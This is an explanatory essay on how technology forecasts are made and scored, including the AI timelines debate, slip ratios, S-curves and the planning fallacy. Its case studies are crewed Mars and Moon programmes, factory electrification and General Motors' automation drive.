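# Expected and Actual Pace of Technological Progress, and the Debate over AI Timelines

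## How technology forecasts are made and checked

A technology forecast is a prediction that a new technology will reach a stated milestone, such as a crewed landing on Mars or a driverless car, by a certain date. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) call such a forecast a timeline. The most disputed timelines are for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters expect it within a few years, while others think it will take decades.

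People who expect advanced AI soon usually start from measured trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many AI tests on one scale, estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four or five months. People who expect it later point to technologies that were not delivered by their promised dates and to how little daily life has changed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, said in September 2025 that they expected the world of 2027 to look much like the world of 2025. They expect AI to affect society slowly even if the systems keep improving fast, so the disagreement is at least partly about what counts as progress.

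### What a date refers to

A forecast date can refer to a capability (what a technology can do in a test or demonstration), to adoption (how widely people use it in ordinary work and life), or to an economic effect, such as higher output per hour worked. These may come many years apart, and forecasters often switch between them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in *My Dated Predictions* (2018) that people tend to underestimate how long adoption takes once someone has shown that a technology works.

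Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* has since given rough estimates of the gaps. He allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration, another twenty or more for software to spread widely, and over fifty years of large-scale use before a technology reshapes the economy. The remaining time scale, for hype, is much shorter. These figures are an experienced engineer's rules of thumb, supported by examples he chose himself. One is the operating system Unix, which Bell Labs began in 1969. Microsoft did not adopt Linux, a free descendant of Unix, until 2012.

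Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path differently, into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in the law journal Jotwell illustrates these stages with a company that trains a new language model (invention), someone who builds a legal research tool on it (innovation), and law firms that adopt the tool in large numbers (diffusion). Each stage needs its own measure. Test scores track the models, but only economic statistics can track the final effects. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. He also listed an estimated gain in labour productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. People can reasonably call the pace astonishing or slow, depending on whether they cite the share of adults or the share of work hours.

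A forecast can also be accurate in one sense and inaccurate in another. In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay imagining the years to 2026. *AI as Normal Technology* calls his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, and reports that he has conceded his predictions about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction.

Even when a predicted date has one clear meaning, it can be hard to judge whether it was met, because the technology that arrives may differ from what people promised. Brooks, who has scored his own 2018 predictions every year since, had this problem with driverless taxis. Waymo now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but its staff can send the cars instructions remotely, and he had meant cars that manage alone. He relaxed his definition for one prediction and counted such services. Someone else might have kept the stricter definition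 and scored the same events differently.

There has been little systematic scoring of long-range technology forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reviews the existing studies. One, by Fye and colleagues in 2013, found that about 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for eleven years or more. In another, Albright assessed in 2002 the forecasts that experts had made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. These success rates do not distinguish developments that came earlier than forecast from those that came later.

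### Slip and slip ratio

We can measure how far a forecast missed in two ways. The slip is the delay between a milestone's forecast date and the date it was reached. The slip ratio is the time the milestone actually took divided by the time forecast, both counted from the day of the forecast. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes three large building projects that show how the two can differ.

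| Project | Forecast made | Date forecast | Date reached | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway to Canada's west coast | 1871 | 1881 | 1885 | 4 years | 1.4 |
| Sydney Opera House | 1957 | 1963 | 1973 | 10 years | 2.7 |
| Roof of Montreal's Olympic stadium | 1969 | 1976 | 1989 | 13 years | 2.9 |

Four years late on a ten-year railway is a modest error. Four years late on a two-year promise would give a ratio of 3, worse than either of the other projects. (The opera house figure flatters the planners a little, since what opened in 1973 was a scaled-down version.)

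While a promise remains unmet, only its minimum slip is known. If a firm promised in December 2016 to deliver something by December 2021 and still has not done so by December 2026, the slip is at least five years and the ratio of actual to promised time is at least 2. If the thing arrives in 2031, the ratio will be 3, and if it never arrives, there will be no final figure. Several of the best-known promises about Mars remain unmet. Leaving such cases out of an average makes forecasters look more accurate than they were, because it excludes the slowest cases.

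Early arrivals have ratios below 1, and simple averages that include them mislead in the other direction. A technology that took half the forecast time has a ratio of 0.5, and one that took twice as long as forecast has a ratio of 2. The errors are proportionally equal and opposite, but the ratios average 1.25, as if technologies generally arrived late.

### Median dates, most likely dates and scenarios

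Careful forecasters usually spread probability over many years, then have to pick one number to report. The median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the single most likely year, and it can fall well before the median.

A forecaster in 2026 might give an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 47% spread thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The forecaster also gives an 80% chance that the event will not happen in 2027, so there is little reason to doubt the forecast if it doesn't happen that year.

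A scenario is a single detailed story about the future, and its writers have to set the events in particular years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, who helped produce the scenario *AI 2027*, says that a vague account is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to think through, even if each is improbable. Every added detail makes the whole story less likely, whatever year it is set in. The year may also have been chosen earlier in the writing, and by publication it may not be the median or modal forecast of anyone involved.

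*AI 2027* came close to this. When the team began drafting, its timing matched the median forecast of its lead author, Kokotajlo. By the time they published in April 2025, his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, here AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work) had moved to 2028. Lifland's was 2031, though most of the team still thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year. Newspapers later compared 2027 with the team's newer medians and wrongly reported the whole difference as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project corrected this error in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

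### Doubling and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in each equal period, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Suppose a technology is at 1% of the level a job requires and doubles every year. After *t* years it is at 2^*t* per cent, which is 8% after three years. It reaches 100% when 2^*t* = 100, so *t* = log 100 ÷ log 2, or about 6.6 years.

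| Years from start | Level (% of requirement) | Height on a logarithmic chart (mm) | S-curve with a ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 30 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 45 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 60 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 75 | 19.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 90 | 28.3 |
| 6.6 | 100 | 100 | 33.6 |

On an ordinary linear chart 100 millimetres tall, the second column also gives the curve's height in millimetres. The curve stays near the bottom for three years, then rises steeply, covering half the total height in the last year. On a logarithmic chart of the same size, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the same growth is a straight line rising 15 millimetres a year. After three years, someone who extrapolated the seven-percentage-point gain on the first chart at aLinear rate would expect to reach the top in another 39 years, while someone who extended the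 line on the second would expect to reach it in 3.6.

An error in the starting level changes the forecast less than an error in the doubling time. If the technology really began at 0.5% rather than 1%, it needs one more doubling and arrives a year later. If the doubling time is two years instead of one, the wait grows from 6.6 years to 13.3. The forecast is furthest off if the trend stops.

Many real trends do slow down. An S-curve looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling, as when a product runs out of new buyers. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why nobody can see this coming in early data. In the commonest S-curve, the logistic, a quantity *y* grows at the rate

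*k* × (1 − *y*/*L*) × *y*

where *L* is the ceiling and *k* the initial growth rate. While *y* is small compared with *L*, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and drops out, which leaves *k* × *y*, the equation for pure exponential growth. The last column of the table follows this formula with a ceiling at half the required level. After two years it stands at 3.8% where the exponential stands at 4%, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. Yet this technology will never be able to do the job.

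More precise measurement does not always improve a forecast. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, so no one could estimate the ceiling from earlier data, even if the data were unlimited and error-free. A similar problem can arise in real markets, because early sales come only from a product's first buyers, who may behave quite differently from the cautious majority.

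Sceptics about exponential trends who fit S-curves to early data have a poor record too. Their curves tend to place the turning point close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues cite the many predictions that world oil production was about to peak, made while production kept rising. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, likewise reports that fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) finds that an S-curve fits AI's record better than an exponential does, but given this bias, the better fit does not settle whether AI trends will bend. Some trends hold for a very long time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) points out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, was a good guide for nearly 50 years.

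### The planning fallacy and Amara's law

Two generalisations about forecasting error come up constantly in arguments over timelines, and they rest on very different amounts of evidence.

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar projects ran late. They attributed it to what they called an internal approach, in which planners think through the steps of the project and neglect how long such projects usually take. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap may be unlikely, but with ten independent ones at 10% apiece, the chance of at least one is 65%. Adding a safety margin is seldom enough, because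 the adjusted estimate stays too close to the first guess. Kahneman and Tversky recommended an external approach, which starts from the record of a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. They admitted that no one had yet systematically evaluated their procedures.

Buehler and colleagues tested the planning fallacy by asking 37 psychology students, all near the end of an honours thesis, when they would hand it in. On average the students forecast 33.9 days but took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they forecast an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished within their own worst-case forecast. The true average delay was longer, because these averages leave out four students who had not finished two semesters later. Students who forecast longer times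 did tend to take longer (the correlation was 0.77), so a biased forecast can still be quite informative. In a later experiment, the optimism disappeared when the researchers had people connect their past experience to the task at hand.

*Backward planning* reports that other researchers have found the same bias in many kinds of personal and paid work. It is less certain how far the bias extends to technology forecasts. A company head promising a product resembles the thesis student, but may also have a reason to exaggerate, such as needing to raise money. Outside observers differ from the student because they predict other people's work, and in the last experiment by Buehler and colleagues, observers *overestimated* how long other people would take.

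Amara's law holds that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, found that nobody is sure when Amara first made it, and the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider quoted a very similar "modern maxim" in 1965.

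Shane Greenstein offers a reasonable explanation for the pattern in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026). He argues that engineers overlook everyday obstacles like purchasing rules, training and incompatible systems, and later overlook how many small adaptations accumulate once people have worked through those obstacles. Digital music is one of his examples. The MP3 format made it easy to send songs over a network, but the Napster years brought the industry lawsuits and falling revenue, and licensing and subscriptions took two decades to turn that capability into streaming.

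Amara's law is supported by examples, but not by experiments like those on the planning fallacy. It does not specify how long the short run lasts or how to measure an effect, so it is hard to see what historical evidence would count against it. The closest evidence is indirect and gives it little support. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extended past trends in many technologies and compared them with what followed. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than predicted, but this tested a statistical method, whereas Amara was talking about human judgement. *Futurism's Track Record* reports its author's impression, from reading many old predictions, that futurists were good at judging what would prove feasible but too optimistic about when. The author wishes that someone would do a proper survey.

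The doubling example does show one way the pattern in Amara's law could arise. Suppose an enthusiast expects the technology in the table to improve in a straight line and be ready in five years. At year three the enthusiast expects 60% and gets 8%. But if the doubling continues, the real level overtakes the straight line shortly after year seven and then rises far above it. If the technology instead follows the S-curve with the 50% ceiling, the early shortfall is almost the same, but the real level never overtakes the straight line.

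## Settling the Moon and Mars

People have been promising dates for a crewed trip to Mars since at least 1962, but no crew has set out. Nobody has stood on the Moon since 1972. NASA, the US space agency, did meet its deadline of landing people on the Moon by the end of the 1960s, with five months to spare, and the price of sending cargo into orbit has since fallen steeply.

### Dates promised for Mars and for space colonies

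In 1952 Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer who later led the design of the Saturn V Moon rocket, published a detailed plan to send 70 people to Mars in ten ships. *Humans to Mars*, a NASA history of such plans (Portree, 2001), reports his calculation that ferry rockets would have to make 950 flights to carry everything into orbit, using $500 million worth of propellant. By 1956 he had reduced the plan to 12 people in two ships, which would require 400 launches, two a day for seven months.

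In 1954 he wrote that people would go to Mars, but that they would not be ready for a century or more. By 1962, better engines had changed his mind. McNutt and Delamere (2017), in *Human Exploration of Mars*, quote his new view that a large expedition would be possible in "fifteen or twenty years", for a tiny fraction of the yearly US defence budget. No such expedition had taken place by 1982. A defender could reply that he had forecast only that one would be possible, and that nobody paid to find out whether he was right.

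In 1969 President Nixon asked a committee, the Space Task Group, what should follow the Apollo Moon landings. Von Braun, by then at NASA, told the group that two nuclear-powered ships could leave on 12 November 1981 and reach Mars the next August. NASA's report that September offered several schedules, with the first expedition in 1981, 1983 or 1986, or at no fixed date. Von Braun expected NASA's budget to peak at $7 billion a year, while the agency's head, Thomas Paine, spoke of $9 billion. The planners also assumed that by 1980 the Space Shuttle, a reusable spaceplane not yet built, would fly 90 times a year to supply a space station and a Moon base.

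Nixon requested $3.4 billion for NASA for 1971 and said only that Americans would eventually go to Mars. He approved the Shuttle in 1972, with a first flight scheduled for 1978. It first flew in 1981 and never made more than nine flights in a year.

In a 1974 article in *Physics Today*, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed that people live in huge rotating cylinders in space, and gave 1988 as the earliest date for one housing 10,000 people. He estimated that it would cost about $30 billion, close to what Apollo had cost, because he expected to make about 98% of the structure from material mined on the Moon. This would avoid most of the launches from Earth, but it required a working lunar mine and a way to launch the material into space. Nobody has built either, and the International Space Station usually houses seven people.

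In July 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, President George H. W. Bush announced what became the Space Exploration Initiative, a plan to return to the Moon and then travel to Mars. In May 1990 he set a deadline of 2019 for planting an American flag on Mars. NASA's planners estimated the cost at around $500 billion over two to three decades. Congress refused nearly all the money, and the initiative ended within a few years. Estimates of the cost of reaching Mars have varied widely. McNutt and Delamere cite one of $400 billion from the 1980s and one of $50 billion from about 1990 for a plan called Mars Direct. They themselves estimate that landing one or two people and bringing them home would cost about $1 trillion.

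Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX, said in June 2016 that the company should be able to launch people to Mars in 2024 and land them in 2025. That September he unveiled the giant rocket now called Starship, which he thought would cost about $10 billion to develop. Both stages would be reusable, tankers would refuel the ships in orbit, and a seat might eventually cost $200,000. He envisioned fleets of up to 1,000 ships leaving at every launch opportunity and establishing a self-sustaining city of a million people in 40 to 100 years. In 2017 he added two uncrewed cargo landings in 2022, a date he called aspirational.

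Other promoters started with even less. Mars One, a Dutch venture announced in 2012, planned to hire a manufacturer to make its rocket. Defector's *Let's Remember Some Publications That Said We Would Get To Mars* (2026) traces how Mars One's target date for a permanent colony moved from 2023 to 2024, then 2025, then 2027, and includes newspaper headlines that repeated the dates. Mars One's commercial arm went bankrupt in 2019.

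### How Apollo met its date

President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Engineers had thought they could reach this goal. McNutt and Delamere recount that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, pushed for a landing on Mars, and that Robert Seamans of NASA talked the president's advisers out of it because the technical means did not exist and would not exist soon.

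Apollo cost about $25 billion in 1970 dollars, or roughly $190 billion in 2015 dollars on NASA's inflation index. At the peak in 1966, NASA received more than 4% of federal spending.

That money was shrinking before anyone reached the Moon. Congress gave NASA $3.75 billion for 1970, down from nearly $6 billion in the peak year. Senator J. W. Fulbright argued that Americans had gone to the Moon mainly to beat the Russians, and by July 1969 they had beaten them. Portree reports a poll from that summer in which 53% opposed a Mars mission and 39% favoured one. Nixon gave priority to ending the Vietnam War. In January 1970 Paine announced the closure of the Saturn V production line and cancelled the last planned landing to free its rocket for a space station. NASA later cancelled two more landings, and the last Saturn V flew in 1973.

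Apollo is good evidence that NASA could keep to a demanding schedule when Congress paid for it. NASA drew up its 1969 Mars schedule with many of the same engineers, but never received the money to test it. That failure is therefore better evidence about NASA's political judgement than about its engineering estimates.

### Starship ten years on

SpaceX first flew the complete Starship rocket in April 2023. It reached orbit on the 14th flight, on 28 September 2026, and released 26 satellites. An engine shut down prematurely on the way up, and AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026) reports that SpaceX ended the flight early for safety.

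On 13 November SpaceX tried for the first time to catch both stages of its Starship rocket in the mechanical arms of the launch tower. The booster, or lower stage, failed to make it back and came down in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The upper stage reached orbit, and the tower caught it the next day after a 22.5-hour flight, Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports. SpaceX had caught three boosters on earlier flights, as Smith (2026) notes in *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit*, so it has now recovered both stages, but never on the same flight.

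Starship still has to demonstrate most of what a Mars mission needs beyond reaching orbit. The upper stage uses nearly all its propellant to reach orbit, so it cannot carry a useful load to the Moon or Mars until other ships refill it. If its tanks hold 1,200 tonnes and each tanker brings 100, refilling takes 12 tanker flights. Published estimates for a Moon landing have ranged from under ten to nearly twenty. Ships must dock, pump very cold propellant while weightless, and keep it from boiling away between deliveries. Neither of Starship's two orbital flights by mid-November included a transfer between ships. Missions must then land on another world, keep a crew alive for months, and, at Mars, produce or deliver enough propellant for the trip home.

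In February 2026 Musk said that SpaceX would turn from Mars to building a city on the Moon. He estimated that a city would take under ten years on the Moon and more than twenty on Mars, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). In an interview that December he said Starship would probably land on Mars, without a crew, in five to six years. In 2017 he had predicted the first uncrewed landing in five years, so the expected wait was no shorter nine years later.

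Musk hopes for an uncrewed Moon landing in 2028. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026) also reports that he sees a considerable chance of a crewed landing before the end of that year. That schedule would leave little time to fix any problems revealed by the uncrewed landing.

### Artemis

Artemis is NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. In March 2019 the Trump administration told the agency to land a crew by 2024 instead of 2028, as NASA had been planning. The date then slipped to 2025, 2026 and mid-2027, according to IFLScience's *Artemis III has already been pushed back to late 2027*. The target is now 2028 again.

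Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 to take four astronauts around the Moon, after missing launch dates in February and March. NASA had already changed the next mission, Artemis III, from a Moon landing to a rehearsal in which the crew will practise docking in Earth orbit with landers from SpaceX, Blue Origin or both. NASA maintained that this did not delay the landing, because it had been aiming for early 2028 since mid-2025. Scientific American's *NASA scraps 2027 Artemis III moon landing in favor of 2028 mission* treated the change as the loss of a 2027 landing.

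NASA first scheduled the rehearsal for mid-2027, but by April 2026 expected it in late 2027. In September the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff that it was about three months behind and that summer 2027 was the "best-case scenario", as Sauers (2026) reported in *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*. In October officials said a summer 2027 launch was on track. They will wait for test results before choosing between the two landers, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

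Isaacman still wants two chances to land in 2028. Payload's *NASA pushes crewed moon landing to Artemis IV* explains that this depends on launching NASA's Moon rocket every ten months instead of every three years. Even at that pace, if Artemis III flies in July 2027, the first landing would come in May 2028 and the second not until March 2029. The landers may also be late. According to SpaceX documents leaked in November 2025, the company's lander would be ready for a Moon landing in September 2028 at the earliest.

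### How late the promises are

The table counts in whole calendar years, up to 2026 for milestones that nobody has reached. Where NASA or von Braun gave several dates, it uses the latest, which makes their forecasts look more accurate.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Date forecast | Date reached | Slip (years) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed Moon landing (Apollo) | 1961 | 1969 | 1969 | 0 | 1.0 |
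| First Space Shuttle flight | 1972 | 1978 | 1981 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Large Mars expedition possible (von Braun) | 1962 | 1982 | Not reached | At least 44 | At least 3.2 |
| First crew leaves for Mars (NASA) | 1969 | 1986 | Not reached | At least 40 | At least 3.4 |
| Space colony of 10,000 (O'Neill) | 1974 | 1988 | Not reached | At least 38 | At least 3.7 |
| Crew on Mars (Bush) | 1990 | 2019 | Not reached | At least 7 | At least 1.2 |
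| Colony on Mars (Mars One) | 2012 | 2023 | Not reached | At least 3 | At least 1.3 |
| Crew on Mars (Musk) | 2016 | 2025 | Not reached | At least 1 | At least 1.1 |
| Crewed Moon landing (Artemis) | 2019 | 2024 | Not reached | At least 2 | At least 1.4 |

Musk's ratio is low only because his date passed recently. If his new estimate for an uncrewed landing holds and a crew follows at the next opportunity, people will land around the end of 2033 and his ratio will be about 1.9. Artemis's ratio will be 1.8 if its crew lands in 2028. Both are within the range for ordinary large building projects. The ratios above 3 are all for plans that no government funded, and they will keep rising until someone pays for such a mission.

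### Why small delays become long ones

A spacecraft can reach Mars on a reasonable amount of fuel only if it launches when Earth and Mars are in the right relative positions. Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth gains about 0.46 degrees on Mars each day and laps it every 780 days, or about 26 months. A mission that misses its launch window by three weeks therefore has to wait about two years for the next one.

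The windows also slow learning. A ship takes roughly eight months to reach Mars, so if it crashes on landing, engineers have about 18 months to find the fault, change the design and prepare the next ship. Musk's timeline of five to six years best fits a departure in early 2031. If SpaceX misses that window, the next one opens in spring 2033 and the landing falls outside his range. One failed landing before the first crewed flight would also add 26 months. The round trip that uses the least fuel lasts about 900 days, including up to 500 on Mars. The Moon is much easier in this respect, because ships can launch every month and the trip takes a few days.

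The steps also have to happen in order. SpaceX cannot send a loaded ship to Mars until it can refuel one, and it wants to land ships without people before sending crews. More money can speed up each step, but engineers still have to wait for a landing to learn from it. Full-scale tests are also infrequent, whereas a software team can run a changed program the same afternoon. Starship's first 15 flights took three and a half years, an average of one every three months, although the last three came within four months.

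Political support for a space programme seldom lasts as long as the work takes. Congress sets NASA's budget every year, while a Mars programme would run through several presidencies. In 2004 George W. Bush set 2020 as the deadline for returning to the Moon, and in 2010 Barack Obama cancelled the programme. SpaceX depends less on Congress because it earns money from its own satellites, but it made Mars a lower priority when Elon Musk alone changed his priorities.

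### Cheaper launches, but no settlers

Advocates of settlement have long argued that people would go once launches became cheap and frequent. Launches have become much cheaper. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, estimated in 2018 that the Shuttle had cost about $54,500 for each kilogram it could carry to low orbit, while SpaceX advertised its partly reusable Falcon 9 rocket at about $2,700, roughly a twentieth as much. Jones also found that typical prices had hardly changed between 1970 and 2000, even though the Shuttle was supposed to lower them. Portree cites an official estimate from about 1970 of $5 million a flight, but each flight eventually cost about $1.5 billion, some fifty times more after adjusting for inflation.

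Launch numbers have risen even faster. SpaceX flew Falcon 9 twice in 2010 and about 165 times in 2025, doubling roughly every two years and four months. Worldwide, orbital launches rose from about 55 in 2005 to more than 300 in 2025.

The two ships of von Braun's planned 1956 expedition weighed 3,740 tons fully fuelled, or about 3,400 tonnes. Falcon 9 typically carries 17 tonnes of satellites per flight, so at its 2025 launch rate it could lift that much in about 15 months. The launch capacity that his plan lacked therefore roughly exists, but nobody is assembling such an expedition.

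Part of the reason is that launching was never most of the cost. The International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes and cost about $150 billion. The Shuttle made 37 flights to it, which at $1.5 billion each account for about $55 billion. Well over half the total was for designing, building and running the hardware. McNutt and Delamere use the station's cost per tonne to estimate the cost of a Mars ship of similar size. They calculate that it would need about 1,300 tonnes in orbit at departure, mostly propellant, and would cost roughly $500 billion. Allowing for nuclear engines and unforeseen problems raises their estimate towards $1 trillion.

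Their method probably overstates the cost of a mission today, because it prices propellant as if it were space station hardware. SpaceX is also counting on cheap launches to let engineers use heavier, simpler parts instead of expensive lightweight ones. Still, Musk's figure of $10 billion for developing the rocket is far below the $1 trillion figure for one short visit, and only an actual mission would narrow the gap.

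Space launch has been one of the fastest-changing heavy industries, though there is still no Mars colony. Looking only at the missing colony would have meant overlooking that progress, while extending the launch trend would have predicted better rockets correctly but given no good reason to expect settlers soon. Most Falcon 9 flights now carry satellites for SpaceX's own Starlink internet service, which has monthly subscribers, whereas a Mars city has no such customers yet.

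## Electric and automated factories

Cheap rockets still have few uses beyond launching satellites. Factories bought electric motors almost at once, but the motors took decades to raise productivity much.

American manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used the history that followed to explain why years of heavy corporate spending on computers had barely raised national productivity. He pointed out that in 1900, about twenty years after the first power stations, people could have said the same of electricity.

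The table uses figures from Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric share of power driving factory machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Rise over previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 72% |

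Electricity's share of factory power rose from 5% in 1899 to 53% in 1919. Devine calls this adoption extremely rapid, and it was fast for heavy equipment. The benefit took longer to arrive. Growth in output per hour slowed slightly over those twenty years and jumped only in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's first power station.

### Why one motor gained little

A steam-powered factory usually had a single engine. It turned a metal shaft about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. In taller buildings, more belts ran up through holes in the floors. The system turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

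Many early buyers of large motors put them where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that this changed little because the machines stayed where they were and the motor still had to turn the shafts. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of a steam engine's power.

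Cheaper power could not have made much difference, because fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product. Even the improved electric systems that followed typically saved only 20 to 25% of the coal. Where fuel was 3% of the total cost, a 25% saving would have cut that cost by 0.75%.

In the 1890s engineers began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 workshops. Managers could shut down one workshop while the rest kept running. They could also lay out buildings more freely. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power by belt from one main shaft.

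Giving every machine its own motor brought the largest gains, although it looked wasteful at first because separate motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one. Each had to meet its own machine's peak load, while a shared motor could be smaller because machines in a group rarely all worked at full load together. With separate motors, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, move one without stopping the others, and run cranes through the space where the shafts had hung.

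In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The reports came from manufacturers who chose to describe their experience to engineering societies, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Still, engineers knew roughly what the motors could do about twenty years before the gains appeared in national figures.

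Old factories could capture only part of this gain. Their builders had stacked the floors to keep the line shafts short, and made the walls and roofs strong enough to carry the shafts. The ideal electric factory was a long, light, single-storey building in which materials moved steadily from one machine to the next, so a manufacturer who wanted one had to build it new. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that most owners waited because it did not pay to scrap a factory that still worked. One shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

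These new layouts are examples of complementary changes, which people must make around a technology before it brings its full benefit. David's study is the standard evidence that such changes determine how fast a transition happens, but the forty years do not measure how long the changes take, because other conditions also changed. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, and investment boomed in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and by David and Wright's figures industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices within a decade, which gave employers a strong reason to save labour. In his 1990 paper, David could statistically link only about half of the 1920s acceleration to the growth in electric motors.

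### General Motors and its plant with Toyota

Roger Smith became head of General Motors (GM) in 1981, when Japanese carmakers were winning many of its customers with cheaper and more reliable cars. He thought GM's main problem was labour costs and that robots would solve it. The Tuck School of Business's *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of his automation programme at $40 to $45 billion. Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* describes a "factory of the future" that GM announced in 1982 for Saginaw, Michigan. GM planned to fill it with 4,000 robots and to cut up to two years from its five-year production cycle.

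GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 driverless carts, at a cost of $500 million, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*. IndustryWeek's *It Came From Japan* reports that robots there smashed into cars, and that faulty computer instructions put the wrong body parts on others. Technicians stopped the line for hours to find the errors. Larry Tibbitts, who later managed the plant, said that just removing the unproven technology had improved production.

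By 1986 GM was the industry's highest-cost producer. It made 11.7 cars per employee that year, compared with 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. These figures exaggerate the gap with Toyota, because Toyota bought more of its parts from other firms. GM's finance chief calculated that the $34.7 billion the company planned to spend over the next few years would have been enough to buy both Toyota and Nissan.

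Meanwhile, GM tried the opposite approach in a joint venture with Toyota called NUMMI, which reopened a closed plant in Fremont, California, in 1984. The plant had been known for strikes and absenteeism, and about 85% of the hourly workers hired in the first 20 months had worked there before. Toyota's managers put them in small teams, let them stop the line when they saw a fault, and used somewhat less automation than a typical GM plant making small cars. The University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* reports that Fremont matched the productivity of GM's high-tech factories. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*, Fremont needed 21 hours of work per car, compared with 40 at Volvo's experimental plant in Uddevalla, Sweden.

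*Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) surveyed car plants around the world and sorted them by their level of automation and how they organised work. "Lean" plants, like Toyota's, kept few spare parts and trained their workers to find and fix problems, while mass-production plants kept large stocks and gave workers narrow jobs.

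| Type of plant | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production, less automated | 41 | 104 |
| Mass production, more automated | 30 | 79 |
| Lean, less automated | 35 | 73 |
| Lean, more automated | 22 | 49 |

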